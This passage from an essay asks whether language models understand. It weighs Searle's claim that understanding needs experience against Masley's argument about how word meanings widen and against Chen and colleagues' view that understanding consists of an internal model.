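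Masley compares "understand" with words that people once used only for humans and animals. We now say that a forklift lifts a crate, and "computer" used to be a job title. Searle would answer that lifting never involved experience, while the dispute is over whether understanding does. The comparison shows that we shouldn't restrict a word to humans out of habit, but it can't show that experience is irrelevant to understanding.

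The answer may depend on what is being understood. It is hard to see what experience would add to EQUATION's grasp of how distance depends on time, beyond a wider knowledge of falling objects. It is easier to see what experience would add to an understanding of love or grief. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not yet had the experiences that go with the word.

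There is no accepted way to measure experience, so nobody can yet say whether a language model meets Searle's condition. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may matter only as a cause of understanding. Perhaps people have to feel love to form an accurate internal model of it, but their understanding consists of the model. In that case, a system that could build the same model from other people's descriptions would understand love without having felt it.
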